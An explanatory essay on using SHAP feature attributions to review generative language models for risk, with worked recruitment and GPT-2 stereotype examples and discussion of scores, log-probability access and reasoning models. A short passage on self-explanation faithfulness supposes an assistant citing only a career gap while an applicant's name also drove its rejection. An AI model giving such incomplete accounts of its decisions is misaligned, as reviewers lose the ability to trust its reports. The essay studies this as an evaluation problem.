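# SHAP explanations of generative model outputs: what feature attributions can and cannot tell a reviewer about risk

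## What a SHAP explanation of generated text is

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a family of methods for explaining why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. The methods take one number that the model produced and divide the credit for it among the parts of the input. Each part's share is called its attribution. If the number is the probability that a borrower will default, low income and missed payments might each receive a positive attribution, and a steady job a small negative one. Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the methods in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and published a software library under the same name. The rule for dividing the credit comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who introduced it in the early 1950s as a way to share the gains of a joint venture among its participants.

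The models in that 2017 paper return numbers, whereas a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, returns text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The essay *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which splits into eight tokens. Given those eight, an LLM computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (about 200,000 for GPT-5) comes next. In the essay's example, "No" is the most likely, at roughly 36%. The system then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It typically picks by sampling, a random draw weighted by the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies.

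Someone reviewing a generative model for risk, before or during its use, may be given a chart that shows the prompt with some words shaded red and others blue. Such charts may appear in finance, for example. *Shapley in Context* (2026) proposes using Shapley values for LLM predictions on text to help manage model risk, the risk a firm takes on by relying on a model that may be wrong or that its staff misunderstand.

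According to *text plot*, the SHAP library's guide to the chart, red marks text that raises the model's output when it is present and blue marks text that lowers it. The guide's example is a film review that a small sentiment model scored for how positive it was. The score is −2.17 with the review's words hidden (the "base value") and 3.63 with them in place. SHAP assigns +2.39 to "lovable", +2.22 to "impressive" and −0.78 to the sentence "Many of the jokes fall flat". All the shares in the chart add up to 5.80, the difference between the two scores.

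Charts for generated text look much the same but need more careful reading. In SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs*, the prompt is "I know many people who are Russian." and the analyst has fixed the reply in advance as "They love their vodka!" The library feeds the model this reply and scores how likely each token was. The score for "vodka" rises from −9.30 to −6.92 (less negative means likelier). "Russian" gets +2.65, slightly more than the entire rise, because some of the other words lower the score. With "Greek" in the prompt instead, the nationality gets only 0.16. For the reply's first token, "They", "Russian" gets −0.49. The same word in the same prompt is therefore red for "vodka" and blue for "They", so a reviewer needs to know which token's score the chart divides among the prompt's words.

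### Turning a reply into a number

So someone must choose an output score, the single number that the attributions divide. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the log probability of one chosen token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses the probability of the whole reply, and rates a prompt token by how much including it raises that probability. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) mentions two more options, the sentiment of the reply and its similarity to the reply to the full prompt. Its experiments use similarity, with prompts that list a patient's symptoms and a model that suggests a disease.

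SHAP also needs the score the model would have given with less of the input. The analyst removes different combinations of input parts (tokens, sentences, fields of a form) and records the score for each coalition, meaning each subset of parts left in the prompt. However, a model built to take a complete input has no way to mark a part as absent. Shapley regression values, a technique from 2001, avoided this problem by training a separate model for every subset of features, which is infeasible for an LLM. Lundberg and Lee instead left the model unchanged and averaged its output over the values that the missing features might have taken. With text, the analyst can delete the missing parts or replace them with other text. Naudot and colleagues delete them, even when this leaves an empty prompt, reasoning that an empty string is still a valid input for an LLM.

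*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that Shapley values have no well-founded theory for open-ended generation, and that current feature attribution suits tasks with a closed set of answers, such as classification. The objection seems right about where the difficulty lies. Shapley values can be computed from any numbers assigned to the coalitions, and the calculation cannot reveal whether those numbers missed the point of a three-paragraph reply. This is much less of a problem when a system's final output is one of a few fixed verdicts.

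### A recruitment assistant

In one of the easier cases, a company uses an LLM as a recruitment assistant. The prompt has three parts: the applicant's name (N), a gap in the applicant's career (G) and the requirements of the job (J). The output score is the probability that the assistant writes "not recommended". An analyst runs all eight combinations of parts and gets the scores below, which are made up for illustration.

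| Parts left in the prompt | Probability of "not recommended" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| N | 0.10 |
| G | 0.30 |
| J | 0.20 |
| N and G | 0.50 |
| N and J | 0.20 |
| G and J | 0.40 |
| N, G and J | 0.70 |

The concern behind the example has some basis. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen LLMs as hiring screeners in a paired audit. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no gap or a significant gap of 0.37 to 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a model is biased, or in which direction.

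The made-up assistant writes "not recommended" with probability 0.70 when every part of the prompt is present and 0.10 when the prompt is empty. To divide the difference of 0.60 among the parts, Shapley's method adds them one at a time, credits each change in the score to the part just added, and averages each part's credit over every possible order. It averages because the credit depends on the order. Adding the name first leaves the score at 0.10, but adding it after the gap raises the score from 0.30 to 0.50.

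| Order of adding | Change from N | Change from G | Change from J |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, G, J | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| N, J, G | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| G, N, J | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| G, J, N | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| J, N, G | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| J, G, N | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.133 |

The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

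$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all the parts, $S$ is a coalition that doesn't contain part $i$, $|S|$ is the number of parts in it, and $v(S)$ is its score. The term in square brackets is the amount part $i$ adds to that score. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which the members of $S$, and no others, come before $i$. With three parts, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single part, and 1/3 for the pair of other parts. For the name, the sum is 1/3 × 0.00 (added to nothing) + 1/6 × 0.20 (added to the gap) + 1/6 × 0.00 (added to the job requirements) + 1/3 × 0.30 (added to both), or 0.133.

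### Why this average

Shapley defended the formula as the only rule that meets a short list of conditions. Modern accounts usually list four: efficiency, symmetry, the null player and additivity. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Shapley value* gives the original three axioms, in which the null-player condition is part of the efficiency axiom.

Efficiency means that the attributions sum to the score for the full prompt minus the baseline, here 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. Every row of the table of orders sums to 0.60, so the averages do too. This assumes that each coalition has one fixed score, which may not hold for an LLM that samples its replies. In Shapley's original setting, a coalition with no members has a value of zero, but the recruitment assistant with an empty prompt still has a 0.10 chance of writing "not recommended", and no part of the prompt gets credit for that.

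Symmetry requires equal attributions for two parts that add the same amount to every coalition, but parts with equal attributions can add different amounts to the same coalition. The name and the job requirements both get 0.133, so a chart would show them in the same shade of red. The job requirements add 0.10 or 0.20 whatever else is in the prompt, while the name adds nothing unless the career gap is there too.

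A null player is a part that never changes the score, whichever other parts it is combined with, and its attribution must be zero. The name looks like a null player if you test it alone or with only the job requirements, but it isn't one, because it changes the score when the gap is also present. A zero attribution doesn't prove that a part is a null player, since a part that raises the score in some coalitions and lowers it in others can average out to zero.

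Additivity means that if an analyst adds together two scores for the same prompt, each part's attribution for the total is the sum of its attributions for the two scores. This is useful for text because the log probability of a whole reply is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. In *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, an eight-token prompt and a six-token reply give 48 attributions, one for each pairing of input and output token. The analyst can add up a prompt token's six attributions to get its attribution for the entire reply.

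Splitting the 0.60 into what each part of the prompt contributes alone and what appears only in combination gives the same three Shapley values and makes the name's 0.133 easier to understand. The gap alone contributes 0.20, the job requirements alone 0.10, and the name alone nothing. Name and gap together produce 0.20 more than they do separately, and all three together add a further 0.10 that no smaller combination accounts for. The Shapley value divides each of these joint effects equally among the parts involved, so the name gets half of the 0.20 and a third of the 0.10. Its entire value therefore comes from interactions with other parts of the prompt. The equal split is a convention for treating players in a game fairly, and it fits prompts a little awkwardly. One could just as reasonably say that the name turns a tolerable career gap into a disqualifying one, and credit the name with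 the whole 0.20.

### Removing one part at a time

A much simpler test is to take one part out of the full prompt and see what happens to the score. This is the leave-one-out effect:

| Part | Shapley value | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|
| Name (N) | 0.133 | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 |
| Career gap (G) | 0.333 | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 |
| Job requirements (J) | 0.133 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
| Sum | 0.60 | 1.00 |

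The leave-one-out effects add up to 1.00, although there was only 0.60 to explain, because they count joint effects more than once. Removing either the name or the gap also removes the extra 0.20 that the two produce together, so that 0.20 counts twice. The 0.10 that needs all three parts counts three times. Naudot and colleagues give a starker example with two parts, where the score is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Removing either part lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the effects sum to 2.

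Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, criticise single removals for failing to capture interactions between features, and say that the Shapley value captures them because it is calculated over every subset. Single removals can also fail in the opposite direction from the example in the table. If the prompt mentioned the career gap in both the CV and a cover letter, deleting either mention alone might change nothing, so each would have a leave-one-out effect of zero, whereas the Shapley value would share the credit between them.

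Still, the leave-one-out effect has a plain meaning that the Shapley value lacks. The assistant is 30 percentage points more likely to write "not recommended" with this name in the prompt than with no name. For a reviewer worried about discrimination, that may well be the more relevant figure, and the Shapley value of 0.133 would understate it. Leave-one-out also needs fewer runs, four instead of eight for three parts and 21 instead of more than a million for twenty. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) is about using even fewer, by approximating all the leave-one-out effects at once.

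### The theorem behind SHAP's popularity

Both figures are defensible, but the Shapley value became the standard one, in good part because of a theorem in Lundberg and Lee. Three earlier methods had already applied Shapley's rule to models: the 2001 technique, Shapley sampling values in 2014 and Quantitative Input Influence in 2016. Lundberg and Lee observed that these and three other popular methods (LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation) all produce explanations of the same form: a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. They proved that only the Shapley values have all three properties they said such an explanation ought to have. Local accuracy means that the constant and the numbers add up to the model's actual output. Missingness means that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least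 as much as before in every coalition, its attribution must not go down.

Without local accuracy, an explanation can imply an impossible probability. In the recruitment example, adding the leave-one-out effects to the baseline of 0.10 gives 1.10.

Lundberg and Lee also ran a small user study. In one task, a made-up sickness score was 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. Thirty people divided the credit for a score of 2 between the two symptoms. Shapley's rule gives each symptom 1, whereas the leave-one-out effect of each is −3, since removing one symptom raises the score from 2 to 5. Across this task and a similar one about prize money, people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is decent evidence that the rule matches how people like to share credit in simple puzzles. However, the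 participants fully understood how the scores were produced, and no reviewer understands an LLM that well.

The theorem guarantees one right answer only after someone has chosen the score and how to handle absent parts. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every attribution method makes assumptions and that the definition of absence is often the most consequential choice in the Shapley family. An absent feature can be averaged over its typical values or over the values that fit the remaining features. These two methods give different Shapley values unless the features are independent, and the words in a sentence are strongly dependent. Two analysts could therefore reach different explanations of the same reply, each using the Shapley values that are uniquely correct for their choices.

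### Attribution to the prompt, to training data, and the model's own account

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls the word "attribution" overloaded because some researchers use it for finding a source that supports what a model wrote, while others use it for finding the training text that led the model to write it. A SHAP chart of a prompt instead shows how the score responds to parts of the prompt, with the trained model held fixed.

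Training-data attribution traces an output to the documents the model learned from. For the recruitment assistant, it might point to old hiring manuals or to forum posts about people who take time off. This can help explain why the model came to treat that name and a career gap as it does, which switching parts of the prompt on and off can't reveal. Shapley's rule works here in principle, with training examples as the players, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, the model would have to be retrained for every coalition. Practical methods take shortcuts, which give different results. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve of these methods on seven models and five tasks. Scores agreed moderately well between methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients (how the model's error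 responds to small changes in its settings) or overlap in wording. Agreement between methods that used different kinds of information was low and varied with the task.

A reply can also reflect a fact that is both in the prompt and already learned in training, so deleting it from the prompt may not change the reply. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts existing methods, one of them Shapley-based, to separate the passages of a prompt that shaped the reply from those that only repeated what the model had already learned. In the Shapley version, a passage counts as having shaped the reply if its share of the total credit is at least the average. This rule is crude because at least one passage must fall below the average unless all the shares are exactly equal.

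A reviewer can also ask the assistant why it wrote "not recommended", and will get a fluent answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers it unlikely that such answers come from introspection, and notes that they can change from run to run on an identical input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) has a workable test: a faithful account mentions a factor if and only if that factor influenced the decision. Removing the name lowers the probability of "not recommended" from 0.70 to 0.40, so an assistant that always chose the more likely verdict would have changed its verdict. If it gave the career gap as its only reason, its account would fail the test because it left out the name.

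Self-explanations do have some value, however. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave models' explanations to other models, which had to predict what the first models would do. The explanations improved predictions for every model in the study, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong guesses. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit an input to change their own decision, and larger models did this more reliably. One rationale-based prompting style produced smaller edits that were closer to what a human would have chosen but less faithful to the models' own decisions. The explanation that reads best to a reviewer may therefore be the least trustworthy.

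## Choosing the output score to be explained

A reviewer can ask how likely the model was to write a given reply, how different the reply would have been without some part of the prompt, or how much harm the reply could do. Each question needs its own output score.

| Output score | What it measures | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of a fixed reply | How likely the model is to write exactly this text | The model's probability for every token of the reply |
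| Probability of one token | How likely the model is to write one particular word at one point | The probability of that token |
| Similarity to the original reply | How much the reply changes when parts of the prompt are missing | The text of the replies and a way to compare texts |
| Rating by a classifier or a judge (a second LLM) | How harmful, negative or evasive the reply is | The text of the replies and a rater with known error rates |

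### Scoring a reply that stays fixed

To compute the log-probability of a whole reply, the analyst has to keep the reply the same, usually by teacher forcing. The analyst gives the model the prompt and records the probability of the first token of the chosen reply. The analyst then adds that token to the text, even if the model would have picked a different one, records the probability of the second token, and continues to the end of the reply. The analyst repeats this for every coalition, so only the prompt changes.

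Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, combine the token probabilities into one score:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with some parts missing, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the fixed reply, $y_{<t}$ is the reply tokens before it, and $\ell$ is the length of the reply. They average over the tokens so that the reply's length doesn't dominate the score. They use logarithms because log-probabilities tend to behave more like a sum of separate contributions than probabilities do. The SHAP library's teacher-forcing class returns log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), for each reply token separately. For unlikely tokens, log-odds and log-probabilities are nearly equal.

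Scoring the log-probability of a fixed reply avoids the randomness of sampling, but the score covers only one exact wording. If the recruitment assistant became less likely to write "not recommended" and more likely to write "not a good match", the log-probability of "not recommended" would fall although the applicant would be no better off. The probability of a single token has the same weakness, and works best as a score when the system must answer with one of a few labels and the first token shows which label it chose.

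### "They love their vodka!" step by step

The SHAP notebook with the vodka reply uses GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, but anyone can download it and read its probabilities. The analyst writes eight versions of "I know many people who are Russian.", changing only the nationality, and keeps the reply the same. The analyst then wraps GPT-2 in the teacher-forcing class, adds a component that hides words, and runs the explainer. SHAP gives these results for "vodka":

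| Nationality in the prompt | Score for "vodka", full prompt | Attribution to the nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | −6.92 | +2.65 |
| Italian | −9.34 | +0.78 |
| German | −9.48 | +0.73 |
| Greek | −9.94 | +0.16 |
| Spanish | −10.25 | −0.03 |
| Australian | −11.19 | −0.39 |
| American | −11.33 | −0.52 |
| Indian | −11.16 | −0.67 |

The baseline is −9.30 in every row because the eight prompts are identical once their words are hidden. The remaining words in the Russian prompt matter little. The word "are" gets −0.16, "many" gets −0.13, and the others get less than 0.07 in either direction.

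The chart shows "Italian" in red, at +0.78, yet the full Italian prompt makes "vodka" slightly less likely than the hidden prompt does (−9.34 against −9.30). Other words in the sentence, mainly "are" at −0.44, cancel its effect. A word can therefore be red even when the prompt as a whole lowers the score.

Converted from log-odds to ordinary odds, the baseline score of −9.30 is about 1 in 11,000, and the score of −6.92 with "Russian" in the prompt is about 1 in 1,000. "Vodka" is therefore about eleven times as likely with "Russian" as at the baseline, and it is about eighty times as likely as with "American". That is good evidence that GPT-2 associates Russians with vodka. But even when the prompt says "Russian" and the reply has already begun "They love their", GPT-2 would continue with "vodka" only about once in a thousand tries. The analyst chose the stereotype and measured how much the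 prompt raises its odds. To find out whether users would ever see it, a reviewer would have to let the model write freely.

### The scale can change the finding

In the recruitment example, the name and the job requirements each receive an attribution of 0.133 on the probability scale. Their attributions differ if the analyst takes the natural logarithm of the same eight probabilities before applying Shapley's rule.

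| Output score | Name (N) | Career gap (G) | Job requirements (J) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "not recommended" | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.60 |
| Log-probability of "not recommended" | 0.27 | 1.17 | 0.51 | 1.95 |
| Log-odds of "not recommended" | 0.56 | 1.72 | 0.76 | 3.04 |
| Log-probability of any other verdict | −0.29 | −0.56 | −0.25 | −1.10 |

A change in log probability depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. Adding the job requirements to an empty prompt doubles the probability from 0.10 to 0.20, which counts as 0.69. Adding the name to the other two parts raises it from 0.40 to 0.70, which is three times as many percentage points but a smaller ratio, so it counts as only 0.56. The job requirements have much of their effect at low probabilities, where the same increase in percentage points is a larger ratio, while the name has all of its effect at higher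 ones.

The last row of the table uses the same assistant and the same eight runs, but scores the chance that the applicant is not rejected. The name now matters slightly more than the job requirements. This is surprising because, on the probability scale, switching to the opposite verdict would only have flipped the signs of the attributions.

Probability is the natural scale for a reviewer who wants to know how many more people the assistant rejects, since thirty extra percentage points means thirty extra rejections per hundred applicants. Logarithms suit rare outputs. If a sentence in the prompt raises the chance of a dangerous reply from one in a million to one in a thousand, it adds only 0.000999 on the probability scale, but a company with millions of users would want to know about it. In practice, the scale is often some form of logarithm because that is the software's default, and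 a reviewer who sees only the colours can't tell which scale was used.

### Comparing replies as text

Many analysts can see only the text the model returns. They can generate a reply for each coalition and score how closely it resembles the reply to the full prompt. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) turns each reply into a list of TF-IDF word weights, in which common words count for less. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 for identical word use and 0 for no words in common. A token's attribution is the average similarity over the sampled coalitions that contain it minus the average over those that don't.

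That last step takes a plain difference of averages, whereas Shapley's rule gives the smallest and largest coalitions more weight than the ones in between. The plain difference across all eight coalitions of the recruitment example would attribute 0.125 to the name instead of 0.133. The gap is small here, but the values would no longer add up to the 0.60 they are meant to divide.

To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether those words got less credit than the real ones. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when an LLM rated the words, and 0.017 when importance was assigned at random. Random ratings should show no difference on average, so the 0.017 suggests roughly how much noise the test contains, and TokenSHAP's result is only about twice that. Horovicz and Goldshmidt call for scores that capture meaning better.

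Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried five text-based scores in their method, MExGen, alongside the log-probability of the fixed reply:

- *Sim* compares embeddings of the two replies. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent the meaning of a text.
- *BERT* matches the replies token by token, using an embedding of each token in its context.
- *BART* gives the new reply to a second language model and measures how likely that model is to produce the original reply from it.
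- *SUMM* does the same with a second model built for summarising.
- *Log NLI* uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

SUMM is a reconstruction by Monteiro Paes and colleagues of what the SHAP library does when it can see only text. SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* describes this as approximating the log-odds with a text similarity model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues concluded from studying the code that the log-odds come from the second model. A chart made this way can look exactly like the vodka chart even though none of its probabilities come from the model under review.

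They then checked whether the scores rank the parts of a prompt in the same order, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On 1,000 news articles summarised by DistilBART, a small summarising model, the correlation was 0.91 between Sim and BERT and 0.95 between BART and SUMM. Log-probability's correlations with the five text-based scores were only 0.43 to 0.58, and 0.44 to 0.47 when another small model answered questions about a passage. The paper's introduction describes some text-only scores as giving explanations close to those from log-probabilities, which seems generous for correlations of this size. Analysts who use different scores will often disagree about which sentence mattered most.

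In a second test, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked parts of each text, up to 20% of its tokens, and measured how much the reply changed. They recommend log-probability where it is available, because its rankings did well whichever score was used to measure the change. Among the text-only scores, BERT came closest to log-probability.

By the same test, MExGen beat the SHAP library's own method in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 57.0 against 38.5 on question answering, but only 22.2 against 20.2 on summarising one set of news articles (a higher score means the deletions did more damage). Plain leave-one-out was close behind MExGen's more elaborate versions throughout.

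The choice of score also affected how the models' own explanations compared with computed attributions. Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model, ranked the parts of news articles by their importance to its summary. MExGen's Shapley-style variant scored 19.0 to the model's 9.5 when measured with log-probability, and 14.4 to 12.4 with BART. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on the other set of articles, again with BART, the scores were 14.0 and 13.5. Someone who ran only this last comparison would conclude that asking the model is nearly as good as computing attributions.

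People's preferences differed from the results of the automated tests. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed explanations of summaries to 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. Of these, 57% thought the BERT-based explanation better reflected how the model had produced the summary, and 35% chose the one based on log-probability. The researchers take this as a sign that text-only access may sometimes be no disadvantage, but they concede that the survey measured perception. The participants could not see what the model had relied on, so the result is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

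### How a similarity score can miss a risk

Suppose a medical assistant's prompt contains the sentence "The patient is a child" and an instruction about style, and the reply is "Take one 5 mg tablet twice a day with food". Without the sentence about the patient, the assistant writes "Take one 50 mg tablet twice a day with food". Without the style instruction, it writes "Have a single 5 mg pill morning and evening at mealtimes".

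Nine of the ten words in the tenfold overdose match the original, so the cosine similarity of plain word counts is 0.90. The harmless rewording shares only three words with the original and scores 0.29. The leave-one-out effect is therefore 0.71 for the style instruction and 0.10 for the patient's age, which makes the style instruction look seven times as important. Embeddings would handle the rewording much better, but they would probably still rate the two doses as very similar because only one digit changed. The recruitment assistant has the same problem, since "recommended" and "not recommended" differ by one word.

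A similarity score also doesn't show whether a change made the reply more or less harmful. Suppose a prompt consists of a harmful request and an instruction to refuse such requests, and the model refuses. Without the instruction it complies, and without the request there is nothing to refuse, so removing either part changes the reply completely. If the similarity is 1 for the refusal and 0 for everything else, the request and the instruction each get a Shapley value of 0.5, and a SHAP plot shows both in red, the color for positive contributions.

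A harm rating that is 1 when the model complies and 0 otherwise separates the request from the instruction. The request gets +0.5 and the instruction −0.5, which is what a reviewer would want to see. Ratings of refusal or sentiment work the same way and also need only text. However, the attributions explain the rater as well as the model. If a harm classifier reacts to the word "kill", it may flag advice on how to kill a frozen computer program, and the chart will attribute the harm to whichever part of the prompt brought up the program. A reviewer should read some of the rated replies before trusting the chart.

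### When the provider withholds log-probabilities

All of these scores are available for models with published weights, but the first two are mostly unavailable for the leading commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 return log-probabilities only if the developer switches reasoning off, and the original GPT-5 models give an error. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes the same restriction for the newer family, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow developers to switch reasoning off. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface that lets developers call Claude models with OpenAI's software ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty.

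Partial access to log-probabilities often isn't enough for teacher forcing. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested several OpenAI models got log-probabilities only for the chosen token and a few alternatives, five in one test and twenty in another. When the analyst deletes half the prompt, the next token of the fixed reply may be too unlikely to appear among them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore assume access to log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary when they use them as the score. If the analyst switches reasoning off to get log-probabilities, the attributions describe a configuration that the company may not be using.

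A reviewer who can see only the output text, not the probabilities, can still use similarity scores and ratings, or record whether the system gives a particular verdict. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* warns that recording the verdict detects only changes in the most likely token. Suppose the recruitment assistant always writes "not recommended" when the probability of that verdict is above one half. Of the eight coalitions, only the full prompt exceeds one half, so the name, the career gap and the job requirements each get an attribution of exactly one third, even though the career gap was the most influential part on every scale in the table.

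The analyst can do better by sampling the model's verdict many times for each coalition. The share of runs that end in "not recommended" estimates the probability of that verdict. A prompt with three parts has eight coalitions, so 200 runs of each takes 1,600 calls.

Sampling is often unavoidable. Developers used to reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature setting, but OpenAI tells them to remove it from requests that use reasoning, and Anthropic's interface returns an error for values below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models. In one version of their method, Naudot and colleagues store the model's first reply to each coalition and reuse it, which gives each coalition a single score, but some of those replies may be unusual.

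### Long replies

If the recruitment assistant writes a three-paragraph assessment, the reviewer may care about one sentence, such as a remark that the career gap raises doubts about commitment. A score for the whole assessment mixes that sentence with everything else. Even the five-token vodka reply has this problem. In the Indian prompt, "Indian" lowers the score of "vodka" by 0.67 and raises the scores of "They", "love" and "their" by a total of 0.53. Its attributions to all five reply tokens add up to −0.20, which makes the nationality look unimportant.

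The opposite approach, a separate set of attributions for each reply token, soon produces too many numbers to read. A 200-token prompt and a 300-token reply give 60,000 of them. A sensible compromise is to pick out the claim that matters and add up the attributions for its tokens only. With text-only access, the analyst can ask a judge whether each new reply makes that claim, which also catches the claim when it is worded differently.

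Teacher forcing can understate the prompt's influence on claims that come late in a reply. When the model scores the third paragraph, its input includes the first two. If the first paragraph mentions the applicant's name and the two-year gap, deleting them from the prompt doesn't remove them from that input. Their attributions for the third paragraph may then be close to zero even though both facts shaped the assessment. A small attribution for a late sentence therefore means only that the prompt adds little to what the reply has already repeated.

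### Reasoning models

Reasoning models make this problem much worse, because they write a stretch of working text before they reply, often a long one. The chance of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ then depends on all the reasoning texts $r$ that the model might have written first:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

An analyst who holds one reasoning text fixed and varies the prompt measures only the second factor, $p(y \mid x, r)$. Suppose the recruitment assistant is a reasoning model whose reasoning always ends in a decision that its reply follows. Its reasoning ends in "reject" in 70% of runs with the full prompt and in 40% without the name. If the analyst keeps the reasoning from one run that ended in "reject", the reply is "not recommended" whatever the analyst deletes from the prompt, so every part of the prompt, including the name, gets an attribution of zero. If the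 model instead generates new reasoning for each coalition, removing the name lowers the probability of rejection from 0.70 to 0.40.

For most risk questions, the second procedure is the right one. It reruns the whole system for each coalition and scores the final replies, so it covers every route by which the name can affect the verdict. It is also the only procedure open to most outside reviewers. Anthropic's compatibility interface doesn't return Claude's reasoning, and its main interface can return a summary of it. A summary isn't enough, because the model wrote its reply after the full reasoning. Without the full text, a reviewer can't hold the reasoning fixed, score it as an output, or tell at which step the name came in.

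## Choosing the input parts and how to remove them

The recruitment assistant's prompt was already divided into a name, a career gap and a set of job requirements. Most prompts are continuous text, so the analyst has to decide where to divide them. The analyst also chooses which text to keep in every version of the prompt and what, if anything, should replace a removed part. These decisions can change the attributions even when the model, the full prompt and the output score stay the same.

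| Input part | What it can reveal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Whether a single number or word ending mattered | Hundreds of values, many of them for fragments of words |
| Word | Whether a particular word mattered | Removing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence |
| Sentence | Which statement or instruction mattered | Doesn't show which word in it was responsible |
| Retrieved passage | Which document the reply depended on | Passages with the same content share the credit |
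| Form field | Whether one recorded fact about a person mattered | Free-text fields mix many facts |
| Image region | Which object or area of a picture mattered | The result depends on where the outlines run |

Smaller parts give more detail, but each additional part doubles the number of coalitions. Eight sentences have 256 coalitions, and an analyst can run them all. Two hundred tokens have more than 10^60, so the analyst can run only a tiny fraction of them. A token-level chart is also harder to read, because a dozen words may share the credit for one idea.

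Removing a single word can change the meaning of a sentence. If an application states that "the applicant has never been convicted of fraud", deleting "never" turns this into a statement that the applicant has been convicted. The assistant would probably become much more likely to reject the application, so "never" would get a large attribution. That attribution would mostly reflect how the assistant treats people with fraud convictions, and this applicant has none. Deleting the whole sentence would only produce an application that doesn't mention convictions, like many real applications.

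Combining inputs into larger parts hides details. If the analyst treats the name and the career gap as one part called "applicant details", that part gets 0.45 and the job requirements get 0.15. A reviewer looking for discrimination would learn almost nothing, since the 0.45 could come entirely from the gap.

MExGen, a method by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, starts with large parts and divides only the highest-scoring ones. This saves many runs, but it can miss a sentence in which one phrase raises the score and another lowers it by the same amount. In their survey, 56% of participants preferred charts with this mixture of sizes and 44% preferred whole sentences, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

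### Splitting one part changes the others

Suppose the analyst switches tokens on and off, so that "career gap" becomes two parts, "career" and "gap", and neither has any effect without the other. The assistant, the prompt and the 0.60 to be divided are the same as before, but the attributions change:

| How the analyst divides the career gap | Name | Career gap (total) | Job requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
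| One part | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| Two tokens, both needed | 0.092 | 0.383 | 0.125 |
| Ten tokens, all needed | 0.027 | 0.465 | 0.108 |
| Two mentions, either one sufficient | 0.175 | 0.283 | 0.142 |

When the gap was one part, the name received half of the 0.20 that the name and gap produce together and a third of the 0.10 that requires every part, for a total of 0.133. With the gap split into two parts, SHAP divides the 0.20 among three parts and the 0.10 among four, so the name receives 0.067 plus 0.025, or 0.092.

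After the split, the job requirements have an attribution of 0.125. This includes the 0.10 that they add alone and a slightly smaller share of the effect that occurs only when every part is present. Before the split, they were tied with the name, which now has the lowest attribution in the chart.

A longer description of the gap makes the difference larger. "Did not work between March 2021 and June 2023" takes about ten tokens. If the assistant could detect the gap only with all of them present, the name's attribution would fall to 0.027, a fifth of its original value. This is an extreme case, because a model could usually interpret the sentence with a word or two missing.

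Splitting can also raise the name's attribution. Suppose the part for the gap covered two statements, one in the CV and one in the cover letter, and either is enough to tell the assistant about the gap. If they are split into separate parts, each gets 0.142, the same as the job requirements. The name gets 0.175 and ranks highest in the chart.

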